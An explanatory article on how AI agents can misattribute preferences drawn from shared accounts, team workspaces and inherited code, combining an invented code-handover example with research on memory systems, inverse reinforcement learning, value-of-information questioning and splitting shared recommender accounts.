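# Misattributing preferences in shared accounts, team workspaces and inherited code

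## Whose preferences does a shared account, workspace or codebase record?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as editing files, answering mail or booking travel. People seldom spell out everything they want, so the agent fills the gaps with workspace evidence, meaning anything it reads and infers wishes from, including chat history, saved memories, documents, settings, code and version history. Much of this evidence comes from someone or something other than the person now asking, perhaps a relative on the same account, a colleague, a previous owner of the project or another AI tool. The principal is the person the agent is acting for in the current task. Misattribution means treating a preference as the principal's when the evidence for it came from someone or something else.

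In an invented example, Dana has taken over a billing service from Omar, who has left the company. Omar wrote most of the code, but a teammate made some of the commits (recorded changes to a codebase, each with a named author, a date and a message), and a coding agent that Omar ran in his last months there made others. In her first week, Dana asks her own agent to "add an export function in the usual style".

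The agent finds three existing export functions. Omar wrote two of them, with the abbreviated names `exp_inv` and `exp_cst`. The coding agent wrote the newest, which catches every error and returns an empty file without a warning. All three write to the company's audit log, which the teammate insists on whenever she reviews code. All three also stop at 5,000 rows. Omar set that limit because the mail server that delivered the files rejected bigger attachments, and the coding agent copied it. The company has since retired the server.

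From this the agent could conclude that Dana likes clipped names, wants errors silently ignored and wants exports to stop at 5,000 rows. She has expressed no view on any of this and hasn't yet written any of the code. The names would only irritate her briefly, but the row limit could do much more harm. In a month with 7,200 invoices, the finance department would receive 5,000, with no sign that the rest were missing.

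Requests like Dana's are common. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes a ticket that reads "add CSV export for SBOMs" (an SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a list of the components inside a program). The ticket doesn't specify which service handles the lists, what the existing export pattern is or where the tests go, so the AI fills in those details itself. Red Hat's solution is to have the AI scan the codebase before work begins and treat the repository as the single source of truth. The scan can find the existing pattern, but it cannot show whether anyone on the current team wants it.

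### From evidence to action

An agent reads evidence, records it, retrieves it and applies it. These steps follow the life of a memory item as described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), where a system writes the item from source evidence, updates it and merges it with others, retrieves it in a later session and lets it influence a claim or an action. A single request may need only reading and applying. The agent can lose track of who wrote the evidence at any step.

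When Dana's agent reads a source file, it gets lines of code with no names beside them. It has to get the names from the version history, for instance with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line. Even then it may get the wrong name, since version history is an unreliable guide to authorship. Chats have a related problem. Models mostly learn from conversations with a single "user" role, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, and systems that take input from several people typically put it all into that one role. The model then has to work out from the text which person a label such as "user" or "I" refers to, a task called role grounding.

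Personal files need the same care. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents on personal computers, includes a task in which the agent infers a user's lasting photo-editing preferences from an email thread that contains annotated pictures and the user's confirmation. The confirmation matters because, without it, a remark in the thread could reflect the other correspondent's taste.

A memory system is software that extracts facts and preferences from past interactions, stores them and returns them to the agent later. The information it keeps depends on the format of its entries. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark of the extraction step, one extraction prompt specifies entries with a text and a type, which can be fact, preference, intention, rule or other. Every turn of the input conversation has a role label, but the entries have no field for the speaker. A model may still write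 a name into the text, but "Prefers short function names" also fits the format and doesn't identify whose preference it is.

*Weaver* (2026), a system that draws on a person's past conversations to answer new requests, prompts the model to identify whose preferences or experiences each passage describes, and not to treat the assistant's advice as a preference the person has adopted. If Omar's coding agent once suggested catching every error and Omar never replied, a model following this kind of prompt should not infer that he prefers to catch every error.

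Even when a system extracts preferences carefully, it can lose them in storage. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as using a user ID only to separate data stores, and as overwriting the older of two conflicting statements. Overwriting suits a private chat, where people do change their minds. In a team channel with a single store, the system would treat Omar's "I want semicolons between the columns" and Dana's later "I want commas" as one person's change of mind, and keep only the preference for commas.

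Retrieval systems usually return the stored entries most similar to the current request, so an entry about exports will match Dana's request no matter who the entry came from. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to read an entry and its relevance do not establish that a preference applies to the person receiving it. The paper's system lets agents pool experience about how to do a task and which preferences to consult, but an agent can retrieve the preferences themselves only from the current principal's own store (user-bound retrieval). A pooled entry might prompt Dana's agent to check which separator she wants, but the answer would come only from her store. This safeguard assumes that each store holds one person's wishes, which is not true of a shared account.

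Applying a preference can also obscure whose it is. Suppose the agent knows that the clipped names are Omar's but uses them to match the rest of the file. It commits the new function, `exp_ord`, under Dana's name. A month later, git blame lists Dana as the author, which looks to another agent like first-hand evidence that she likes clipped names.

### Four settings

The problem occurs in four common settings, which differ in whether anyone recorded the author, whether the agent can still ask, and how far the earlier practice binds the newcomer.

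A shared account is one login that several people use, with all their activity in a single history. Matthews, Liao and Berkovich (2016), in *She’ll just grab any device that’s closer*, found that people in households commonly shared accounts and devices, including phones, although many technologies assume a single user. People now share AI chat subscriptions too. An interviewee told Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, that on a shared account "you can't tell who did what". Another interviewee, who shared an account with a mathematician, noticed that he introduced himself in his prompts and began doing the same ("I'm a UX/UI major") so that personalization could work for both of them. Co-users are often easy to reach, but unless they label themselves like this, the history contains little to distinguish them. One person's preferences shouldn't be applied to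 another. If an assistant assumes that a wife shares her husband's fondness for vegetarian recipes, it would at worst spoil her dinner plan. But if he has told it to leave out warnings and she then asks whether two medicines mix, following his preference could do her real harm.

In a team workspace, such as a project channel or a shared folder, most items have someone's name attached, and colleagues are there to ask. The difficulty is scope, meaning which people and projects a stored preference should apply to. A team's template for client reports applies to everyone, but a request for bullet points applies only to the colleague who made it. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, and everyone. Even the narrowest scope is useful, because the same person may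 ask a wordy agent for terse replies and a terse agent for detail.

With inherited code, the version history still shows who wrote it, but those people have often left. Dana, as the newcomer, also has more reason to take the code into account than an old chat, because the code runs, other programs may depend on it, and Dana is now responsible for it.

Output from other tools, or from the agent's own earlier sessions, may not reflect any person's preference. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used the company's coding agent, Codex, to build a product of about a million lines, with no code written by hand. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and at first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team also required Codex to check the shape of incoming data but did not specify how, and noticed that Codex seemed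 to favor a library called Zod. An agent that later found Zod throughout the repository could mistake it for a house rule, although no engineer had asked for it. The engineers noticed it and left it in place, which is weak evidence that they do not mind.

### Producer, wish and application

It is easy to confuse three questions about a piece of evidence: who produced it, whose preference it expressed, and whether that preference applies to the current principal. Omar typed the 5,000-row limit, but the limit came from a mail server constraint. The coding agent typed the error handling, which may not reflect anyone's preference.

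Even a person's own words are an uncertain guide to what that person wants from others, since someone who writes curt messages may want full replies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark on how people like an assistant to interact with them, builds preference profiles from transcripts of characters in conversation. It treats the way a character speaks as only a starting guess that better evidence should override, and gives the most weight to how the character reacts to other people's styles. Inaction is even weaker evidence. According to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people and agents in joint creative workspaces, a user who stops intervening while an agent works may simply have other priorities, so the agent should not take the silence for approval.

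Provenance is the record of who or what produced a piece of evidence, when, and on whose behalf. Even a complete record does not settle whether that person's wish still holds, or for whom. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing memory among several agents, therefore checks a statement's source and its current applicability separately. Its example is a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after the customer has cancelled the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests the same situation in an experiment. A memory derives from a record of day 31, a new record replaces the old one on day 68, and the agent must decide on day 79, when nobody has updated the memory. The memory still links correctly to its source, but it is out of date. So an instruction that Dana gave last spring may no longer apply to her, while one that Omar gave may apply to her in full.

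Wang and colleagues formalize this. Each memory entry *e* has a set G(*e*) of user-agent pairs for which it is valid, and a set D(*e*) of pairs it can reach without exposing private information about the user it came from. Only pairs in both sets, G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*), may have permission to read the entry. Pairs that include Dana would fall outside G for Omar's taste in function names and outside D for his home address.

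### Preferences, conventions, accidents and lapsed decisions

Omar's clipped names are a personal preference, which does not bind anyone else. The audit log entry is a group convention, a practice that a team or household expects its members to follow, so Dana's agent should include it whether or not she likes it. The silent error handling is an accident that nobody chose. The row limit is a decision whose reason no longer applies.

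Lapsed decisions also trouble human newcomers. According to Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a short essay for software teams, the motivation behind decisions is one of the hardest things to track in a project, and a newcomer who doesn't know it can only accept or change a decision blindly. The essay proposes a short numbered file for each significant decision, with its context and consequences. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded. One line from Omar about the mail server would have given Dana's agent reason to ask whether the limit still made sense.

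All four kinds look alike in the code, as recurring patterns. Counting the patterns does not help much to tell the kinds apart, since colleagues repeat a convention because the team expects it and a coding agent repeats an accident because it is already in the code. One kind can also turn into another. Song and colleagues found that newcomers to accounts shared among strangers often copied the existing folder structures, and that some people saw their own habits gradually become conventions. So whether anyone chose a practice is a poor test of whether it binds people now.

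Following someone else's practice is often still right. Dana asked for "the usual style", and in a codebase she joined this week, that most likely means the codebase's style, whatever her own is. If the accounting program that reads the exports is set up for semicolons because Omar's files have always had them, an agent that switches to commas to please Dana breaks the import. Hu and colleagues similarly note that a coding procedure may carry over from one employee to another while the contributor's naming convention may not.

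An agent can be right to name the new function `exp_ord` to match its neighbours, but it is mistaken if it then saves "Dana prefers clipped names". That false belief causes trouble later, in a project that Omar never touched.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

When an agent doesn't know who wrote the code, we can work out what it should believe about Dana's preferences if we assume how likely each person is to be the author and how similar their tastes are. We can't tell from theory alone whether those assumptions hold in real workspaces.

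Field studies examine who shares what, and how. Song and colleagues surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36, recruiting in Korea and starting from their own contacts, social media and online university communities. Their percentages therefore do not generalise to all users, and the participants were describing their own behaviour. Such studies can establish that one history contains several people's wishes, but not what an assistant inferred from the mixture.

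Experiments can test the inference, because the experimenter writes the conversations and knows who said what. In *GroupMemBench*, the strongest memory system averaged 46 percent accuracy on questions about group conversations. But Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a baseline retrieval system had failed to answer, so the figure describes hard cases, and the everyday failure rate could be much lower.

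Repository studies examine real commits, sometimes in great numbers, and can trace how a pattern spreads and whose name is on it, but they mostly can't show people's motives. A first-hand account such as Lopopolo's gives some motives, for one team at the company that makes the agent.

Product documentation describes what a vendor intends, such as whether memory belongs to an account, a project or a person, and who can switch it off. Someone still has to test the product to find out whether it works that way, and a new release can change how it works.

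## What can be inferred in theory when the author is unknown

Before agents worked on shared documents and code, robotics researchers studied what a household robot could infer about people's wishes from the state of a room it had just entered. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already been acting in the room, so its condition partly reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The robot finds the vase intact, though relatively few ways of moving about the room would have left it so. This suggests that Alice cares about the vase, so the robot should go around it.

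Shah and colleagues use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a person's goals from their behaviour. The usual method requires a record of the behaviour, but theirs uses only the end result, which is also what an agent has when it opens a file without knowing how the file came about.

### Summing over possible pasts

The method represents Alice's wishes as a set of weights, θ, on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. A negative weight on broken vases means she wants to avoid them. Alice starts in an earlier state and acts for a number of steps. The robot arrives afterwards and sees only the current state, *s*₀.

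For each candidate θ, the robot predicts how Alice would have acted. The model assumes that she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. These predictions give a probability to every possible history τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions. The robot then adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in the state it sees:

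p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where the sum runs over every history τ that ends in *s*₀

It settles on the θ that makes *s*₀ most likely.

The following invented numbers illustrate the sum. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time walking either through the vase or around it. Only one of the 1,024 possible histories leaves the vase intact. If she doesn't care about vases and picks her route at random, the probability of finding it intact is 1 in 1,024. If she cares but slips up once in a hundred crossings, the probability is about 0.9. The intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 900 to 1. After one crossing, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1.

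Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds, including a room where a toy train moves along a track by itself. The robot put no weight on the train's position because it revealed nothing about what Alice wanted. To work this out, the robot had to know how the room behaves without her. Similarly, an agent that finds silent error handling in a file needs to know what a coding agent tends to write without specific instructions. Otherwise it will attribute the choice to a person.

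In another room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. It was intact only because she never went near it, so the robot learned nothing about vases and broke this one. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it also considered pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. Similarly, if Omar never had to export anything confidential, his never encrypting exports is weak evidence of his view of encryption.

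The original method needs a fully known world and hand-chosen features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of this with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That makes the approach more practical, but that state still came from one actor with one goal.

In all the rooms that Shah and colleagues tested, Alice both acted earlier and gives the current instruction. An agent working in an inherited codebase or on a shared account can't assume that one person did both. The researchers briefly address this problem under future work, where they suggest that one could model the environment as the product of several people with different goals. These people would share the "frame" conditions, such as not breaking vases, but have different tasks, which would help the robot tell conditions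 and tasks apart.

The idea would correctly treat the audit log entry in Dana's inherited export functions as a shared condition and the clipped names as Omar's own. But it would treat the obsolete row limit as a shared condition too, because all the functions have it. Shah and colleagues also mention that the robot could ask Alice about any conflict between its inference and her instruction, which would have caught this mistake.

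### The options the author had

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of the world as one kind of evidence among many, alongside demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. In each case they model the person as choosing from a set of options, often without meaning to communicate anything, and as more likely to choose options that she values more. If *r*(*c*) is the value of option *c* to her, the model in its simplest form is

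P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(*c*′)), where the sum runs over all the options *c*′

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best. If two options differ in value by 1, a person who chooses her favourite 90 percent of the time has a β of about 2.2.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate inference from the state of the world with a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have chosen to avoid it, and the robot should too. Their mathematics differs slightly from the original method, which adds up the probabilities of the possible pasts. They average the value of the pasts that end in the observed state, and compare this with the averages for other states the person could have left behind.

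When an agent infers preferences from someone's work, it helps to know what options the person had. Suppose a project runs a linter, a program that rejects code that breaks style rules, and the linter accepts only one naming style. Every author then uses that style whatever their taste, so the names aren't evidence of what anyone likes. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot doesn't observe implicit options and may get them wrong, which can lead it to the wrong conclusion about the person.

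Their model also lets a robot combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, if the pieces are independent of each other once we know the person's preferences. This is reasonable when one known person produced all the evidence, but it can give badly wrong results when the author is unknown.

### Ten names by one unknown author

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Programmers who want to join words in a name can write `exportInvoice`, which they call camelCase, or `export_invoice`, which they call snake_case. Dana's agent has to add a function to a file that contains ten names, all in camelCase. One person wrote the file, but the version history doesn't show who. Assume that:

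- a person who prefers camelCase uses it for 90 percent of names, and a person who prefers snake_case uses camelCase for 10 percent;
- Dana, the principal, wrote the file with probability *p*;
- if somebody else wrote it, that person's taste is an independent coin flip;
- before looking at the file, the agent considers it equally likely that Dana prefers either style.

A person who prefers camelCase would write ten camelCase names in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a person who prefers snake_case, the probability is one in ten billion. So whoever wrote the file almost certainly prefers camelCase, and the only question is how much we can infer from that about Dana.

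If Dana prefers camelCase, there are two ways for the file to look as it does. Either she wrote it, or somebody else did whose coin flip came up camelCase. Together these have a probability of 0.35 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2). If Dana prefers snake_case, only the second is possible, with a probability of 0.35 × (1 − *p*)/2. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that Dana prefers camelCase:

odds ≈ 1 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*)

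If she is 90 percent likely to be the author, the odds are 19 to 1. At 50 percent they fall to 3 to 1, and at 10 percent to 1.2 to 1, which is hardly better than a guess.

The number of names barely affects the result. At *p* = 0.5, a single camelCase name gives odds of 2.3 to 1 that Dana prefers camelCase, two names give 2.9 to 1, and ten give 3 to 1. A thousand names would also give 3 to 1, because they are evidence only of the author's taste, and the agent is sure of that by then. Unless the agent already knows something about Dana's taste, the names don't help identify the author either, because they are equally likely whether she or somebody else wrote them. If all her earlier projects use snake_case, a file full of camelCase is probably not hers.

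The ten names have the same author, so if Dana didn't write the first one, she didn't write the other nine. An agent can easily miss this and treat each name as if it had its own author, drawn separately. At *p* = 0.5, each name would then be camelCase with probability 0.7 if Dana prefers camelCase (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) and 0.3 if she doesn't. Multiplying ten of these ratios gives (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the agent would be more than 99.9 percent sure of her preference when it should be 75 percent sure. Any agent whose confidence in the principal's taste keeps growing with every matching line makes a version of this mistake.

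Evidence from separate sources does add up. Two such files, each by a separately drawn author, would give odds of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. But if an author picked a style for the first name and copied it for the rest to be consistent, the ten names reflect only one choice, and the odds drop back to 2.3 to 1.

### Colleagues with similar tastes

Treating another author's taste as a coin flip is often too pessimistic, because people who work together learn from each other, review each other's code, and may have joined the team because they like how it works. Suppose another author would share Dana's taste with probability 0.8. At *p* = 0.5, the probability of seeing a camelCase file is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if Dana prefers camelCase and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if Dana prefers snake_case. The odds that Dana prefers camelCase rise from 3:1 to 9:1.

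The agent's guess is wrong only if somebody else wrote the file and that person's taste differs from Dana's. If *p* is the probability that Dana wrote the file and *s* is the probability that another author shares her taste, the probability of a wrong guess is (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). A close-knit team has a larger *s*, so its files are stronger evidence about any one member. If *s* is 0.8, the odds that the guess is right are 4 to 1 even when Dana certainly didn't write the file. With a stranger's file, *s* is 0.5 and the odds are even.

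This helps only if the agent has some idea of *s*, which it can't learn from the file. Colleagues may also write alike only because they follow a group convention, and then their files are a poor guide to what Dana would choose in her own project.

The same calculation applies to the principal's own old work. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that preferences often change, and that people's behaviour can create new preferences as well as express existing ones. If there's a one-in-five chance that Dana's taste has changed since she wrote a file, the odds are 4 to 1 that the file matches her current taste, the same as for a file by a colleague who shares her taste with probability 0.8.

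### When to ask

If the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of camelCase, an agent that uses it will be wrong a quarter of the time, so the average harm from guessing is a quarter of the harm of a wrong guess. A question takes the principal's time and attention, but a clear answer removes the risk. So the agent should ask if the question would burden the principal less than a quarter as much as a wrong guess would. If Dana would need twenty minutes to undo a wrong guess, a question that takes her less than five is worth asking.

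In general, the agent should ask if the cost is less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) of the harm:

| Probability that the principal is the author | Odds if other authors' tastes are unrelated (*s* = 0.5) | Ask if the question costs less than | Odds if others probably share her taste (*s* = 0.8) | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 to 1 | 5% of the harm | 49 to 1 | 2% of the harm |
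| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 25% | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% | 4.6 to 1 | 18% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 4 to 1 | 20% |

An agent that believed the mistaken figure of 4,800 to 1 would practically never ask.

This rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it would do now and how much better it would do, on average, after hearing the answer to a question. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a guessing game that mixed animals (low stakes) with medical diagnoses (high stakes), this agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for agents that asked whenever their confidence fell below the best fixed threshold. A fixed threshold ignores the stakes, and being 75 percent sure may be plenty for a function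 name but far too little for a limit that cuts off invoices.

An agent shouldn't always act on the more likely preference, because one mistake may do much more harm than the other. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that Dana wants to keep the 5,000-row limit. If it keeps the limit and she doesn't want it, the finance department loses track of invoices, which we could score as a harm of 40. If it drops the limit and she does want it, somebody gets an inconveniently large file, a harm of 2. The expected harm is 40 × 0.25 = 10 for keeping the limit and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 for dropping it. The agent should therefore drop the limit even though Dana probably wants it, and should ask first if the harm of asking is less than 1.5.

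Looking up the author may not improve the agent's guess. In the case with odds of 3 to 1, suppose the agent can find out for certain whether Dana wrote the file. If she did, it should use camelCase. If she didn't, the odds are even, so camelCase is still as good a guess as any. The agent can use camelCase either way, so the lookup on its own gains nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what it may do or the value of its actions. Here the answer does change a belief, but it still can't improve the guess.

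The lookup becomes useful once the agent can also ask Dana, because it then needs to ask only if somebody else wrote the file. This halves the expected number of questions. If a question is worth asking in the first place, the lookup is worth up to half the effort of asking it. Knowing the author therefore helps the agent mainly by showing it when to ask, and a method that evaluates only one step ahead will not account for this benefit.

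The rule also assumes that the agent has to get it right the first time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct it, and often finds no benefit in asking first. This seems right for function names, since Dana will see `exportOrder` in the new code and can fix it with one remark. But correction relies on the user noticing the mistake. Dana might discover a wrong row limit only when the finance department complains, long after the agent has finished the task.

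In a household planning test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Other models asked fewer questions when the researchers had them reason for longer. A language model played the user, so it's uncertain how real people would respond. This agent and Dong and colleagues' agent each serve a single user and learn from that user's own words or choices. The results support the rule for when to ask, but they don't show whether an agent can estimate *p* or *s*.

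### Why behaviour alone does not settle preferences

The calculation so far depends on the assumption that people mostly write names in the style they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent can't learn an assumption like this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the process, including all her biases, that turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour no matter what the person wants.

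Ten camelCase names fit an author who likes camelCase and usually writes what he likes, but they fit equally well an author who prefers snake_case and just as often writes the opposite of what he prefers. If he is the second kind, the odds of 3 to 1 that he prefers camelCase become 3 to 1 against it. Ten thousand more names wouldn't show which kind he is, since both authors would write the same names.

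Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second author, however absurd that author seems. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing at all and has a planner that simply outputs her behaviour. They also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than these, because human biases are so intricate. They conclude that inference needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, and that observation can't supply them.

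This result matters less for naming styles, because hardly anyone tries to write names they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind. The result matters more when two reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions. Omar kept the coding agent's silent error handling, which may mean that he was happy with it, never read the code, or read it on a bad day and let it go. More of the same code won't show which explanation is right, but Omar's comments in a code review might.

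Other researchers have studied how much an agent can infer when it makes its assumptions explicit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a person's actions in a simple grid world. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the model keeps those that human observers also offer. An agent that allowed for Omar's beliefs would consider that he might have set the row limit because he wanted short files, or because he wanted complete files but thought the mail server would reject them.

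*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the most common models before the inferred preferences become wrong. This matters for the naming example, which assumes that authors use their favourite style 90 percent of the time, a figure nobody has measured. A moderate error in that figure would matter little, because an author who uses his favourite style only 80 percent of the time would still produce odds of almost exactly 3 to 1 with ten matching names. The inference is at greater risk when names don't follow the author's taste at all, as when a linter or a manager decides them.

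Novices' preferences are also hard to infer, because their early work reflects their ability as well as what they wanted. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove that the observer can recover the learner's preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. If Omar wrote the export functions in his first month as a programmer, his later code would be better evidence of what he wanted.

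### Several people with different goals

In the naming example the agent serves Dana, and other authors' work matters only as evidence about what she wants. Sometimes an agent has to serve several people at once, as on a family account or in a team channel. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends a standard model, the assistance game, to this situation. In the original game, a robot helps one person and doesn't know at first what that person wants. In the extended game, N people each have their own private goals and provide demonstrations. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their goals, such as the sum of their benefits or the benefit of whoever is worst off.

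In one version of the game, the robot infers each person's goals separately from that person's demonstrations and then combines the goals, so it must know who gave each demonstration. In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that a common inference method, applied to pooled demonstrations, produces behaviour that matches their average. If Omar always separates columns with semicolons and Dana always uses commas, the pooled result describes someone who uses each half the time, which neither of them does.

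When demonstrations aren't labelled by author, an agent can try to sort them by author first. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a model that assumes an unknown number of people with different goals. In simulated tests, it estimated both the number of goals and what they were from unlabelled demonstrations. Researchers have also tried to separate the users of real accounts statistically. Even if the separation were perfect, the agent would still have to work out which group of activity belongs to the person now asking.

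Knowing what each person would choose isn't always enough either. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that a robot serving one perfectly consistent person can learn her best option by watching her and lose nothing afterwards, but that with several people there are cases where its losses keep growing in proportion to time. In an invented example, two colleagues slightly prefer short reports (0.51 against 0.49 on a scale where each person's values add up to 1), and a third needs long ones (0 against 1). Long reports have the higher total value, 1.98 against 1.02, but the robot only sees two people choose short reports and one choose long ones, which doesn't show how strong each preference is.

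People may also change their behaviour if they know that the robot learns from it. Using a classic theorem about voting, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues show that when people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does later, no reasonable method can always prevent them from gaining by misrepresenting their wishes, unless it lets one person decide or limits the outcome to two options. In a grid-world test, a person gained by misrepresenting her wishes when the other person wanted something quite different, but did best by behaving honestly when their goals overlapped. A colleague who adds "everyone prefers weekly reports" to a team's shared memory may be misrepresenting preferences in a similar way.

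Ordinary work is harder to distort in this way, because the person has to live with the result. The follow-up paper proves that if people care enough about the direct consequences of their actions, compared with what the robot does later, honesty is always their best strategy. In one of its examples, three people vote on three options. If a vote has no direct consequences for the voter, a third of the possible preference patterns give someone a reason to misrepresent their wishes. If the direct consequences count as much as the final outcome, the share falls to a ninth.

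By this argument, an agent should trust the code Omar wrote for his own use more than a note he wrote to influence the agent. But the argument concerns what Omar wanted overall, including approval from whoever reviewed his code. If a reviewer insisted on the audit log, his code would look the same whether he thought the log was useful or a waste of time.

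## Field studies of shared accounts: several people behind one history

Shared accounts affected recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, long before they affected AI agents. Most of these systems treat each account as one person. If two people with different tastes share an account, a single profile fitted to their combined history may describe neither.

Separate logins would solve this, but people often don't use them. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, note that log-in screens are a nuisance, especially on a television without a keyboard. People also keep sharing an account when a service offers secondary accounts, which may have fewer features.

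In 2011, the organisers of a film recommendation contest gave contestants ratings labelled with the household member who had given each one, and asked them to predict who had given some further ratings. Services rarely have such labels, which makes their problem harder, so Zhang and colleagues tried to separate people using only the ratings.

### Telling two people apart by their ratings

The method describes each film *j* by a short list of numbers, *v*ⱼ, which it learns from the way many thousands of people rated films. It describes each person *i* by a matching list of weights, *u*ᵢ, and by a number *z*ᵢ for how generously that person rates in general. The rating is then roughly

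*r*ⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ + *z*ᵢ + noise

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching film number and adding up the results.

In an invented example, a recommender describes each film only by how much fantasy it contains, from 0 to 1. Ines and Paul share an account. Ines gives five stars to pure fantasy and one star to films without any, and Paul does the opposite. Each has rated an equal number of films of both types. The best single profile for the account predicts three stars for every film and is wrong by two stars every time. With a separate profile for each person, every prediction is correct.

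The method has to find those two profiles without data on who rated what. It first divides the ratings at random between two hypothetical people and fits a profile to each group. Then it assigns each rating to whichever profile predicts it better, fits the profiles again, and repeats. If we plot each film and its rating as a point in space, one person's points lie close to a flat surface, so the method in effect looks for two surfaces.

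A second profile nearly always improves the fit, even when the account has only one user, because it can follow random variation in that person's ratings. To call an account composite, meaning that several people use it, Zhang and colleagues therefore require an improvement of a certain size:

MSE₁ − MSE₂ > τ × log(*m*)/*m*

Here MSE₁ is the average squared error with one profile, MSE₂ is the error with two, *m* is the number of ratings, and τ sets how strict the test is. An account with 50 ratings needs about six times the improvement of one with 500, because chance can more easily make a short history look divided.

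### How well the separation worked

Zhang and colleagues built 572 composite accounts, so they knew who had given each rating. They made 272 by merging the separate ratings of the two people in a real household from the contest data, and the other 300 by pairing Netflix users at random.

The test scored 0.98 at telling the artificial Netflix pairs from single users but only 0.77 with the real households, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The household score is the better guide to how the test would do on real shared accounts. People who live together probably have more similar tastes than two strangers, which makes them harder to tell apart. The Netflix score is also inflated because Zhang and colleagues built the pairs from users whom their method had already classed as single.

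Working out who rated which film was difficult too. To measure how well the method would score by chance, the researchers ran it on single users' ratings, split at random between two fictitious people. It clearly beat this chance level in 88 percent of the artificial pairs, but in only 41 percent of the real households. Even in the difficult households, it could confidently assign a few films to one person or the other because one profile predicted their ratings well and the other badly.

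The method did worst when the two people had similar tastes, but in those households the mistakes hardly affected the predicted ratings. As in the naming example, confusing two people does less harm when their tastes are alike. A couple who both love fantasy films may still want quite different things from an assistant.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the test to 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each. A standard statistical criterion classed 17,558 of them, about a third, as composite. A more cautious criterion selected only accounts where the second profile helped unusually much. For this, they fitted a smooth curve to the bulk of the accounts and set the threshold where there were twice as many accounts as the curve predicted. This left 4,072 accounts, or 7.5 percent, which they describe as identified with high confidence.

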